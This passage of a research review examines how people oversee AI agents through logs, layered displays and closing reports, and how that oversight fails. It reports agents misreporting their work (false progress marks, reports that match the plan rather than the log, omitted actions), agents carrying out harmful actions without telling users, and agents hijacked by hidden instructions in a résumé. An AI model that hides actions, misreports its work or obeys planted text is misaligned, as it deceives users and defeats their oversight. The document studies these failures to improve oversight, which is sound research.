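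Some diagnosis studies don't score the diagnoses. In *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) had eight people improve workflows that the researchers had deliberately misconfigured. Participants preferred an interactive flowchart with automatic error detection to raw logs and a commercial dashboard, but the researchers left measuring speed and accuracy for later work.

### Activities, actions and operations

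Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, tested a display that is much closer to an expandable log. It covers runs by Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an agent called the orchestrator writes a plan and hands out work to four others, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The display has three layers, named after concepts in activity theory, a framework for describing human behavior:

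- The activity is the whole attempt to answer the user's question. A table lists each plan, the actions in it, the agents involved, and whether each action is completed, failed or not started. A warning icon marks the point where one plan got stuck and the orchestrator wrote another.
- An action is one step of a plan, such as reading a document. Opening it gives a list of the operations inside, with a short description of each and its result.
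- An operation is a single piece of work by one agent, such as opening a web page. Here the reader sees the log entry itself, formatted for easier reading.

Much of the upper two layers comes from the agents' answers to structured prompts, in which they explain their plans and revisions, report the status of each action and judge whether they are making progress. The software then adds summaries of the operations.

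The progress marks are therefore the agents' opinions of their own work, and they can be wrong. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress even though they had found the same article as under their previous plan and had again failed to get the information from it. She opened the details and concluded that they hadn't taken their earlier findings into account. The mistaken mark helped her because she compared it with the agents' actions, but someone who trusted it would have moved on without checking.

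### Twelve developers and four failed runs

Sheng and colleagues recruited 12 people who had built multi-agent systems. The researchers ran Magentic-One on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and chose four runs that had ended in wrong answers. In one of these runs, the agents had to search a government glossary for an acronym that is also the name of a New Testament book, and say what it stands for.

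Each developer spent up to 20 minutes on one run with the layers and up to 20 minutes on a different run with a chronological log. The rest of the interface stayed the same. Three developers read each run in each format. All the developers then explained the errors they had found, pointed to evidence and proposed fixes.

| | Chronological log | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
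| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures named by all three readers of a run | 20% | 58% |
| Failures named by only one reader | 50% | 17% |

The differences in the number of failures and in confidence were statistically significant (p < 0.05). The agreement figures appear to count types of failure. They match 2 of 10 and 7 of 12 combinations of a run and a failure type, and no count of individual failures fits both the percentages and the number of reports. Two people could therefore count as agreeing that the planning was poor even if they objected to different plans.

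The researchers sorted the reports into four types:

- The plan, or a revision of it, was unsuitable for the question.
- The agents skipped an action that was in the plan.
- The orchestrator gave unclear instructions or chose the wrong agent.
- An agent failed to complete an operation.

The layers helped developers most in finding unsuitable plans and skipped actions. To find either in a chronological log, a developer has to work out the plan and then scroll back and forth between it and the operations. One participant called this "challenging and often inaccurate". A skipped action is especially hard to find in the log because it leaves no entry there, but it still has its own row in the table. Another participant said they had never realized that agents could skip tasks.

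It's unclear how much of this benefit came from the layers themselves. Nine participants said the status marks helped them decide which actions to look at. As with the red symbols in VibeTrace, a researcher could add such marks to a chronological log and see how much of the difference remained. Training may also have contributed, since participants had a 5-minute tutorial on the new display and 15 minutes to practice with it.

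### Whether the extra failures were real

Sheng and colleagues had no list of correct diagnoses to check the developers' reports against. They explain that diagnosis depends on a developer's experience and opinions, which makes it hard to say which reports are correct. The published results therefore don't show whether the layers helped developers find more real failures. The averages imply 27 reports with the log and 44 with the layers. If all of these were correct, the layers helped a great deal. If only 24 of the 27 and 26 of the 44 were correct, developers found about the same number of real failures with each display, and the layers raised the number of false reports from 3 to 18.

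The second case is less likely because participants had to support their claims with evidence. The higher agreement is mildly encouraging, but three people who see the same "failed" mark tend to report the same problem whether or not the mark is right. People who name more types of failure also agree more often by chance.

All four runs had failed, so there is no false-alarm rate and d′ cannot be calculated. The layers may have made developers better at finding failures or only more willing to report them.

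The extra confidence is just as hard to interpret. It was justified if the developers' diagnoses were more accurate, but each person gave one overall confidence rating per display, so their confidence in correct and incorrect diagnoses can't be compared. One participant said that with the log they worried about overlooking possible explanations and kept checking. Losing that worry is an improvement only if they had considered the likely explanations.

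One way to test a diagnosis is to correct the suspected step and rerun the agent to see whether it gets the right answer. Sheng and colleagues didn't have time for this, and the test would also be hard to pass. In the second part of the study by Epperson and colleagues, eight new people received a list of the errors that the first group had found and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. Only two succeeded. A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right, because agents can repeat the mistake or make a new one.

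### Raw logs, three layers and five levels

In their experiment with MUSE, Chen and colleagues did check whether the tasks succeeded. Fifteen people from various academic fields each used a data science agent for two tasks, with 30 minutes per task. The six possible tasks included predicting food delivery times and identifying customers likely to cancel a phone contract. A task counted as a success if the resulting program ran and the researchers found no mistakes in how it prepared the data or chose, trained and tested a model.

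Participants supervised an agent as it worked, and nobody told them that it had failed. Each person used one of three interfaces. One of these, MUSE, has a slider with five levels of detail. The first level shows only the title of each stage, such as "Data cleaning". The second adds a summary of what the agent accomplished, and the third lists the substeps. The fourth adds files, commands and chosen settings, and the fifth shows the code and tool outputs.

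| | Raw log | Three layers | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Code edits, reasoning, plans, tool calls, runtime messages | Activities, actions and operations, modeled on DiLLS | Five levels of detail for each stage |
| Automatic warnings | No | Yes | Yes, by the same method |
| Help with checking and repair | None | None | Answers about a step, suggested repairs, verification scripts |
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
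| Average time per task | 26.2 min | 18.6 min | 17.0 min |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

This is the closest any published experiment comes to comparing several levels of detail, but the interfaces also differ in other ways. The three layers came with warnings that the raw log lacked, so either the layers or the warnings could explain the four additional successes. MUSE added two more levels and several tools for checking and repair, but produced no further successes. Developers were significantly faster with MUSE than with the raw log (p = 0.035), but not significantly faster than with the three layers (p = 0.875). To test the effect of the levels alone, a researcher would have to fix the slider at a different level for each group and give every group the same warnings and tools.

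The results for individual participants suggest that experience mattered a great deal. Six people, two in each condition, had more than five years of computer science training or experience developing agents, and they succeeded on all 12 of their tasks. The other participants, three in each condition, succeeded on 1 of 6 tasks with the raw log and 5 of 6 with each of the other interfaces. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense if only experienced people can organize a raw log in their heads.

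All seven unsuccessful tasks lasted the full 30 minutes and every successful one ended sooner, so nobody stopped early with a faulty program. The lower success rate with the raw log may therefore mean that people ran out of time, and it is weak evidence that they would have accepted more bad work.

The warnings also don't fully explain the results. The software raised 39 warnings in the three-layer condition, where participants resolved an average of 0.8, and 36 with MUSE, where they resolved an average of 2.8. People with the three layers thus left most warnings unresolved and still succeeded on nine tasks, so many warnings must have concerned risks that did no harm in that run. The most common type, 56 percent of the total, was that the agent had assumed without checking that a column existed in the data, which causes no trouble if the column is there.

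The study used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, without telling participants which they had. The weaker model triggered 27 percent more warnings, but people succeeded on 13 of 15 tasks with it and 10 of 15 with the stronger one. Practice probably explains the difference in success, because 12 of the 15 participants used the stronger model for their first task.

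The paper gives the confidence figures without labels, apparently in the order used in the table. If so, people with the three layers were less confident than people with the raw log, although they succeeded far more often. Sheng and colleagues, however, found that layers raised confidence. The warnings may explain the difference, since participants with the three layers could see that something might be wrong but had to open a separate editor to investigate. Chance could also explain it, since each condition had five people.

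### Which faults show at which level

The upper levels of a layered log are best at showing problems with the overall course of a run. All 14 researchers in the *Atlas* study preferred its tree of decisions to the standard workspace for understanding what the agent had decided and why. Some found the two displays about equally useful for judging whether the findings contradicted each other or answered the research question.

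These results were ratings, but one participant who kept using Atlas for a week gave a concrete example. The chat summary had led them to think an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. A display of the main steps can correct a misleading summary if it marks the failed step as failed.

Other faults are visible only in the details. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* confirmed that an agent had followed the plan, but later found an error in the code that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000. A single incorrect if-statement ruined a third researcher's entire experiment, and they caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. In all three cases, a completed step labelled "Run the experiment" would have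 been accurate without revealing the fault.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of problem in data science. The agents rarely crashed or made syntax errors, but they often produced results that looked complete despite questionable assumptions or badly processed data. Participants using MUSE were most likely to act on warnings about how the agent had tested its model, requesting seven revisions, compared with two for warnings about the meaning or structure of the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on a warning when the fix is obvious and are less likely to act when judging the warning requires knowledge of the subject.

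In all four types of failure in the DiLLS study, the agent planned badly or didn't do what it should have. Sam's agent did everything he asked but also did something he hadn't asked for, so a table of the run would probably mark all three steps as completed. In MUSE, the second email address would probably first appear at the fourth level, among the commands and settings.

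## Experiments that plant harmful or faulty actions

Sam's agent did what he asked and also sent his invoice to a stranger. Unrequested side effects like this can do serious harm, but they are so rare in ordinary runs that researchers can't easily study naturally occurring cases, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did with wrong answers. Researchers can plant side effects instead, which also lets them know which action is at fault.

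The most relevant of these experiments tested AgentTrace, a display for checking what a computer-use agent has done. People found 3.8 of 5 planted risks with AgentTrace, compared with 2.1 when they had a chat summary and a simplified log. Much of this gain could come from AgentTrace's warning markers and extra information rather than from grouping.

### Making the fault

A fault can be an extra action, such as the blind copy, but Sam's agent could also have left out the attachment or attached February's invoice. Researchers should plant more than one kind of fault, because a log format may make some kinds easier to notice than others. An extra action has its own line in a raw log, but a missing attachment has none. A reader might notice the missing attachment more easily in a grouped log, after opening a step called "Email the invoice" and finding no invoice inside.

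A study should vary the severity of faults separately from how easy they are to see. Emptying the trash does permanent damage, but anyone who knows the word "empty" can understand the command. The blind copy is harder to spot because it is made with a keyboard shortcut. If the severe faults were also the easiest to read, the results would wrongly suggest that people notice faults because they are severe.

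In their study of programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues wrote down what evidence would reveal each of six hidden defects. One program was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged back-to-back classes, so a test with two back-to-back classes would reveal the defect. Another ignored refunds when it added up members' charges. A charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the total should be zero. The first defect was the hardest of the six to catch and the second was the easiest, a difference that the pilot tests hadn't shown. A small pilot may therefore fail to show how hard a planted defect is to catch.

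The simplest way to plant an action is to edit the log. A researcher could add the two blind-copy lines to the log of a run without faults and leave every other line unchanged, but would also have to alter every later screenshot of the draft email.

Researchers can also plant the cause of a mistake and let the agent make the mistake itself. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised through the agents' reading material, memory or tools. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's choice of job candidate. With this method, the agent's later actions and final report are consistent with the mistake, as they would be in real use. But the agent may avoid the mistake or do something the researchers didn't intend, so they may have to collect many runs to get a few usable ones.

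In either case, the rest of the run should succeed. If the invoice never reached Dana, Sam would have a reason to search the log, and the study would then test whether people can diagnose a known failure.

### What the label and the instructions give away

The researcher also has to decide how to label the planted action. They can leave out the second recipient ("Email the invoice"), falsely state that there is only one ("Email the invoice to Dana only"), or include both ("Email the invoice to Dana and blind-copy quickledger"). The last label reveals the fault, so it tests only whether the reader objects.

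The silent label is probably the most realistic. *SEAM* (2026) tested whether computer-use agents would stop when a page showed that their next action would harm someone. In three sets of runs, agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 76.7, 50.3 and 14.5 percent of cases. They carried it out and told the user in at most 1.6 percent. Agents often leave actions out of their reports in harmless runs too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model reconstruct coding sessions from the agent's final report alone, and it recovered only about a fifth of the actions. It did no worse on sessions that later needed human correction, so a user can't treat a report with little detail as a warning sign.

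Instructions can change the results as much as the label does. Li and colleagues gave people ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best candidate, without telling them to look for deception. Only 8.6 percent noticed an attack and 2.7 percent identified it correctly, although 75.3 percent felt confident that they could spot AI risks. In the AgentTrace experiment, people knew they were supposed to look for risks, and they found 42 percent of the planted ones even with the poorer display. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the 42 percent figure is not a sound estimate of what ordinary users notice.

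Not warning participants about faults is realistic, but it can make the formats hard to compare. If more than 90 percent of people miss the fault in both formats, the study needs a very large sample to show which format is better. A reasonable compromise is to tell participants that the agent sometimes makes mistakes without saying what kind or how often. After the study, researchers should disclose the planted faults to any participants who weren't told about them.

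### Why rare faults are harder to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training doesn't remove the problem, which studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also found in radiologists and airport screeners.

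Part of the explanation may be a change in threshold, which is how Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyze it. Signal detection theory shows how large such a change could be. A reader who wants only to be right as often as possible should set the threshold at

```
c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′
```

where p is the share of runs that are faulty. Suppose d′ is 2. If half the runs are faulty, c is 0, and the reader catches 84 percent of the faults and flags 16 percent of the sound runs. If one run in twenty is faulty, c rises to 1.47. The same reader then catches only 32 percent of the faults and flags less than 1 percent of the sound runs. Real people don't do this calculation, and they should flag more readily when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. But the example shows that a hit rate can collapse without any loss of ability.

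Habit and inattention probably also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that people who keep answering "no" may start answering too quickly, before they have found the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, and state their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Both problems seem likely in someone who has read the logs of fifty good runs in a row.

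Real targets can be much rarer than those in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. For coding agents, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3 percent of 355,942 tool calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletes, and users presumably wanted many of those. Dissanayake and colleagues put faults in four of every six tasks, and every run in the AgentTrace experiment contained planted risks. Hit rates from such studies are therefore probably higher than people would achieve in everyday use. Nobody knows how much higher, because searching a picture is a different task from reading a log.

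Frequent faults could also distort the comparison between formats. Readers of an expandable log see the blind copy only if they open "Email the invoice". After three faulty runs in an experiment, they may open every step, but Sam, at home after months of good runs, might not open any. In the raw log, the blind copy is visible without opening anything, although Sam could skim past it. The results of a study with many faults might therefore show the two formats to be equally good when the expandable log is worse in practice.

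Testing this directly would take a lot of people. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 75 percent took about 152 judgements of faulty runs per format. If one run in twenty is faulty, a person who reads 20 runs contributes one such judgement, so each format needs about 152 people and 3,040 readings. A design that needs fewer people would give some participants faults in half their runs and others faults in a tenth, and check whether the difference between formats changes with the fault rate.

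Researchers have had little success making people better at finding rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. An agent interface could copy this method by occasionally testing users with planted faults, though they would probably waste more time on sound runs.

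### The AgentTrace experiment

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, designed AgentTrace for users of agents like OpenClaw, which can run commands on a person's own computer and install add-ons called skills. Its timeline groups actions into steps such as "install dependencies" and "modify local configuration". Readers can open a step to see the actions inside, so the timeline is an expandable log with intent labels. Four other views show:

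- the files, services and other resources the agent touched
- the permissions it used
- what prompted each action
- the changes that remain after the task

The researchers wrote three scenarios in which the agent completes its task but also does something risky. In the first, it gets a Python project running, and the risks include editing `.bashrc`, a settings file that affects every new terminal window. In the second, it installs a third-party skill, which downloads outside material and gives the agent more abilities than the task needs. In the third, it automates a local service but leaves a network port open and a process running in the background.

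Twelve people with varying technical experience examined all three scenarios in AgentTrace and in a baseline display with a chat-style summary and a simplified text log. They answered factual questions, named actions that seemed risky or unnecessary, and said what they would inspect or undo.

| | Baseline | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Planted risks found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
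| Clean-up plan, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| "Calibrated trust", out of 7 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, though some of the published p-values look too small. For comprehension, Peng and Li report a p-value of 0.003, but their test statistic gives about 0.01 in an exact test with 12 people. Gains this large are still unlikely to be due to chance.

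The baseline was a chat summary with a simplified log, not a raw log. A chat summary is the agent's account of its own work, and a simplified log may leave things out. Peng and Li don't say whether every planted action appeared in the baseline. People using the baseline often noticed package installations but missed edits to shell settings, open ports and leftover services. If the simplified log didn't mention the open port, nobody could have found it there. The result is good evidence that a chat summary with a simplified log is a poor basis for oversight, but it is unknown whether AgentTrace would work better than a complete list of actions.

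The timeline can also highlight steps that deserve review, and Peng and Li give four examples: changing shell settings, writing outside the project folder, opening a port and installing packages for the whole computer. Three of these match risks that they describe planting, so some participants may have found the faults by reading the highlights. Such highlights would help in a product if its designers could foresee the risks that users will face. To test the grouping without this help, a researcher could plant a risk that the timeline doesn't highlight. Sam's blind copy would be a good choice, because an interface can't highlight the second address as unexpected without information about whom he meant to write to.

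The clean-up scores have the same weakness as AgentGUI's questions about output files. Participants earned points for naming changes such as modified files, open ports and scheduled tasks, and one of AgentTrace's views lists exactly these changes. Participants using the baseline often gave vague plans such as "I would uninstall it".

### Repeated scenarios and missing false alarms

Everyone in the AgentTrace experiment saw each scenario in both displays, so what they learned from one could affect their answers in the other. The researchers varied the order of the displays, but this may not have removed the problem. People who saw AgentTrace first could remember the edit to `.bashrc` while reading the baseline chat summary, which would make AgentTrace's benefit look too small. People who saw the chat summary first already knew the questions when they reached AgentTrace, which would make the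 benefit look too large.

Peng and Li counted how many planted risks people found, but they don't report how many harmless actions people also named. This matters because AgentTrace could have made people more suspicious of everything. Here is an invented run with 20 actions, of which 5 are risky:

| | Baseline | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions named | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Harmless actions named | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
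| d′ | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The hypothetical reader finds twice as many risks with AgentTrace but is slightly worse at telling risky actions from harmless ones. The real participants may have named few harmless actions as risks, in which case they did get better at detecting risky ones. The published scores fit either possibility. Every run contained planted risks, so the experiment can't show whether people would have approved a sound run.

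The "calibrated trust" score is a self-rating on a 7-point scale, so it doesn't measure calibration. People can't rate their own calibration reliably, because those who are confidently wrong don't know it. Peng and Li say that participants didn't conclude the agent was categorically safe, which is encouraging. But participants' confidence in judging safety rose by 2.3 points while they still missed about a quarter of the risks, and the averages don't show whether those who missed the most were less confident.

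### Where checking breaks down

Dissanayake and colleagues used only one interface, so their experiment tests how people review an agent's work, not which log format is better. It is valuable for its detailed record of what people did before they missed a fault.

Each of the 36 participants had two Python tasks with correct code, two with a silent defect and two with a visible failure. Participants could submit their work only after it passed automatic checks. These checks caught visible failures, with a comment explaining the problem, but not silent defects. The researchers warned everyone at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

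Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). The other 43 tasks went wrong at different points:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| A test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't recognize it | 5 |
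| The participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In the program that ignored refunds, for example, rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not have exposed the error. One participant said they assumed the solution was correct because both the tests and the automatic checks had passed. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested mixed upper and lower case, tried it, and found the defect.

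Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for the others. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Thoroughness ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's tasks, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't necessarily check more.

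Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Knowing they were in an experiment may also explain why people did better after seeing their results halfway through. After failing a task that had seemed to go well, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully from then on.

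Researchers could use the same stages to study logs. For the blind copy, they would record whether each reader opened "Email the invoice", noticed the second address and recognized it as a fault, and what the reader would do about it. If most readers never opened the step, a more informative label might help. If they opened it but assumed the address belonged to an accountant's filing service, changing the layout probably wouldn't help much.

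### Traps for agents and their supervisors

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and did not alter the agent's log. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data.

Twenty-two people, who didn't know what the study was about, did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They watched recordings of Operator working, with its plan in text on one side and its actions on the other. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

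Tang and colleagues write that supervision reduced the risk of falling for a trap in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in 10 tasks, no change in four and a decline in two. In one of the large improvements, the share of people who avoided the ticked box rose from 33.3 percent when they worked alone to 80.0 percent when they supervised. The share who avoided registering for an unnecessary account fell from 40.0 to 25.0 percent.

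Some of this success was due to the agent. When Operator worked alone earlier in the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, only those five tested the supervisor's judgement. The average avoidance rate for these five was 54 percent when people supervised the agent, compared with 33 percent when they worked alone. Supervisors still fell for these traps nearly half the time, even though the agent had asked them to decide.

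Supervision also made people more cautious, but no better at noticing manipulative designs. They often stopped a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulative designs they hadn't noticed. They reported no awareness of a manipulative design in 66 percent of supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. Every website contained a manipulative design, so someone who stopped every task would have had a perfect score, and the study couldn't measure how often supervisors stop an agent for no good reason.

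Two of the interview findings are relevant to grouped logs. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent did things, and one assumed it had picked a product because that product was the cheapest. An intent label might have reduced the guessing. Several people also looked only at the item the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. People reading a log can miss the alternatives too, because it lists what the agent did and may not show what else was on the page.

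Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites with 48 people. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they followed it. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they could see them. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgement.

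A study that counts only the harm at the end could not separate these two effects. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 40 of 100 runs with one interface and 20 of 100 with another, and people stop half of those runs with either interface. The number of harmful runs falls from 20 to 10, although people are no better at noticing faults. Planting the same faults in the same finished runs avoids this problem because every reader has the same number of faults to find.

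## What real sessions and interviews show about reading agent logs

Participants in an experiment read the log because a researcher asks them to, but interviews and observations suggest that developers rarely read it closely at work, where nobody makes them open it. They rely more on the agent's plan, its test results and the report it writes when it finishes. A study of thousands of coding sessions found that these reports mention few of the agent's actions, and that they may resemble the plan most when the agent has departed from the plan.

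### What developers look at

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and 12 worked for Microsoft, where the researchers also work.

The developers rarely watched an agent's log or reasoning while it worked, and only skimmed when they did. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers watched so little partly because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. People who delegate longer tasks might behave differently.

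To check finished work, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer looked only at the plan and the result, and said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Another checked that each piece of work matched the agent's stated reasoning, then read the agent's closing summary. This approach can expose a contradiction, but it can't show that the agent misread the task from the start.

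People also read more closely when more was at stake. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line of code, because colleagues would make decisions based on how well that developer understood it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. But reading every line isn't always enough to understand the code. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the lines "looked legit".

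In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers at work rather than relying on what they said they do. Their experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten. Each engineer used Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that finds the Excel file with a "dashboard" sheet and copies data from it into a new workbook.

The engineers paid most attention at the planning stage. Three checked the files in the folder before they started and carefully read the conversation with the agent. While the agent worked, two engineers looked around the room, and a third reacted to the output with the remark that became the paper's title. At the end, they judged the agent's work mainly by the Excel file it produced. One noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until it got the file right. Nobody changed the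 code further once the file looked correct. Afterwards, without seeing the screen, none of the four could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did.

Catalan and colleagues conclude that the engineers' engagement declined as the task went on. Some of that decline may be harmless, because an engineer has decisions to make before the run but may have nothing to do during it, and few people need to remember how many functions a script has. It is more worrying that the engineers accepted the code after a single correct output, since a script can work on one folder and fail on the next. The researchers didn't plant a fault, so the study can't show what the engineers would have missed. Four people doing one task are also too few to show how common this behavior is.

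### How much of the log gets into the report

A developer who reads the agent's closing report instead of the log sees only what the agent included. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents include, using a public collection of coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers contribute by installing a tool that records their sessions with agents and links them to the resulting code. The release used in the study contained 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83 percent of the sessions came from Claude Code.

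A language model split each report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and the model handled most of the claims that the rules couldn't place. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

```
omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions)
```

Here is an invented log with six actions:

```
1  READ      error.log
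2  READ      test_timeout.py
3  WRITE     config.py
4  EXECUTE   rm -r cache/
5  EXECUTE   pytest
6  EXECUTE   git commit
```

Suppose the agent reports, "I fixed the timeout in config.py and committed the change." The two claims refer to actions 3 and 6, so omission is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. The report doesn't mention the test run or, more importantly, that the agent deleted the cache folder.

In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4 percent of actions. Much of this is due to length. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim counts for at most one action, even a claim such as "I updated all twelve test files", so four claims can cover no more than 7 percent of 59 actions. The figure therefore measures how short reports are compared with logs, not whether agents leave out the actions that matter most.

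Recoverability measures how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action it implied, using six categories such as reading, writing and executing commands. They scored the list with F1, a measure that combines how much of the list is right with how much of the log it covers:

```
F1 = 2m / (g + n)
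```

Here g is the number of entries in the model's list, n is the number of actions in the log, and m is the number of entries that match an action of the same type, with each action matched only once. From the report about the timeout, the model might list one write and one executed command. Both match, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 6), or 0.5. The executed command counts as a match whether it refers to the commit or the deleted cache, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model had correctly identified what the agent did.

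The average F1 was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. If every entry in the model's list is right, an F1 of 0.20 means it recovered only about 11 percent of the actions in the log, not a fifth. In the example, the model recovered a third of the actions and scored 0.5.

Omission was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The paper's abstract reports no such relationship, and in practice the difference is too small for a user to notice.

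### What a reader can't find in a report

Someone who sees only the report about the timeout can't tell that the agent deleted the cache. They could distrust the report in general, but nothing in it points to the deletion. If agents mentioned planted actions as rarely as they mention other actions, the report on a run with five planted actions would mention an average of about 0.5 of them. A study that compares reports with logs should therefore record which planted actions each display mentions.

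Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not test any human readers, and recoverability is a poor estimate of how people would do. They told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken, whereas a developer who reads that a bug is fixed would rightly assume that the agent had opened some files. The developers in these sessions could also look at the code. But inferring actions this way works best for routine ones, so a person could easily get a higher F1 than the model and still not know about the deleted cache.

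These results don't apply directly to grouped logs, which place every action under a step. If each of the three labels for Sam's run counts for one action, omission is at least 0.75. But if the log is expandable, Sam can still find the blind copy by opening a step. With only the labels, he is in much the same position as someone reading a report.

Some products now have users rely heavily on the agent's report. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), an April 10 update to Claude Code made the agent write more self-contained summaries in focus mode because the user sees only its final message. Such summaries might mention more of the important actions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not compare reports from different display modes.

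### When the agent departs from its plan

The developers who treated the plan as a record of the work were relying on the agent to follow it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by turning the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types. They then used two measures:

```
divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|
repair     = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|
```

LCS is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. |P| and |R| are the lengths of the plan and the report. Divergence is 0 when the log contains the whole plan in order. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

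Suppose the agent in the example had planned to look up the error online, edit `config.py` and run the tests. The log contains the edit and the tests but no online search, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the agent then reports doing all three, all three claims fit the plan but only two fit the log, so repair is also 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

Among the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents never carried out 28 percent of the planned steps. The plan is therefore an unreliable record of what happened. Diverging from it doesn't make the work bad, since an agent may have good reasons to change course. Developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had diverged further from its plan.

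Overall, reports did not resemble the plan more than the log, and the median repair was exactly 0. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports tended to fit the log better when agents followed the plan exactly, and to fit the plan better when agents strayed furthest from it.

Part of this correlation may come from how the two measures work. If a log contains few types of action, neither the plan nor the report will fit it well, so divergence and repair will both be high even if the report has nothing to do with the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after allowing for the lengths of all three sequences, but that doesn't rule this out. A better check would be to swap in reports from other sessions and see how much of the correlation remains.

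If the drift is real, people who check an agent's report against its plan could miss it, because the two may agree even though the agent did something else. Intent labels could mislead people in the same way if the software takes them from the plan, as Magentic-UI does, and doesn't update them when the agent departs from the plan.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

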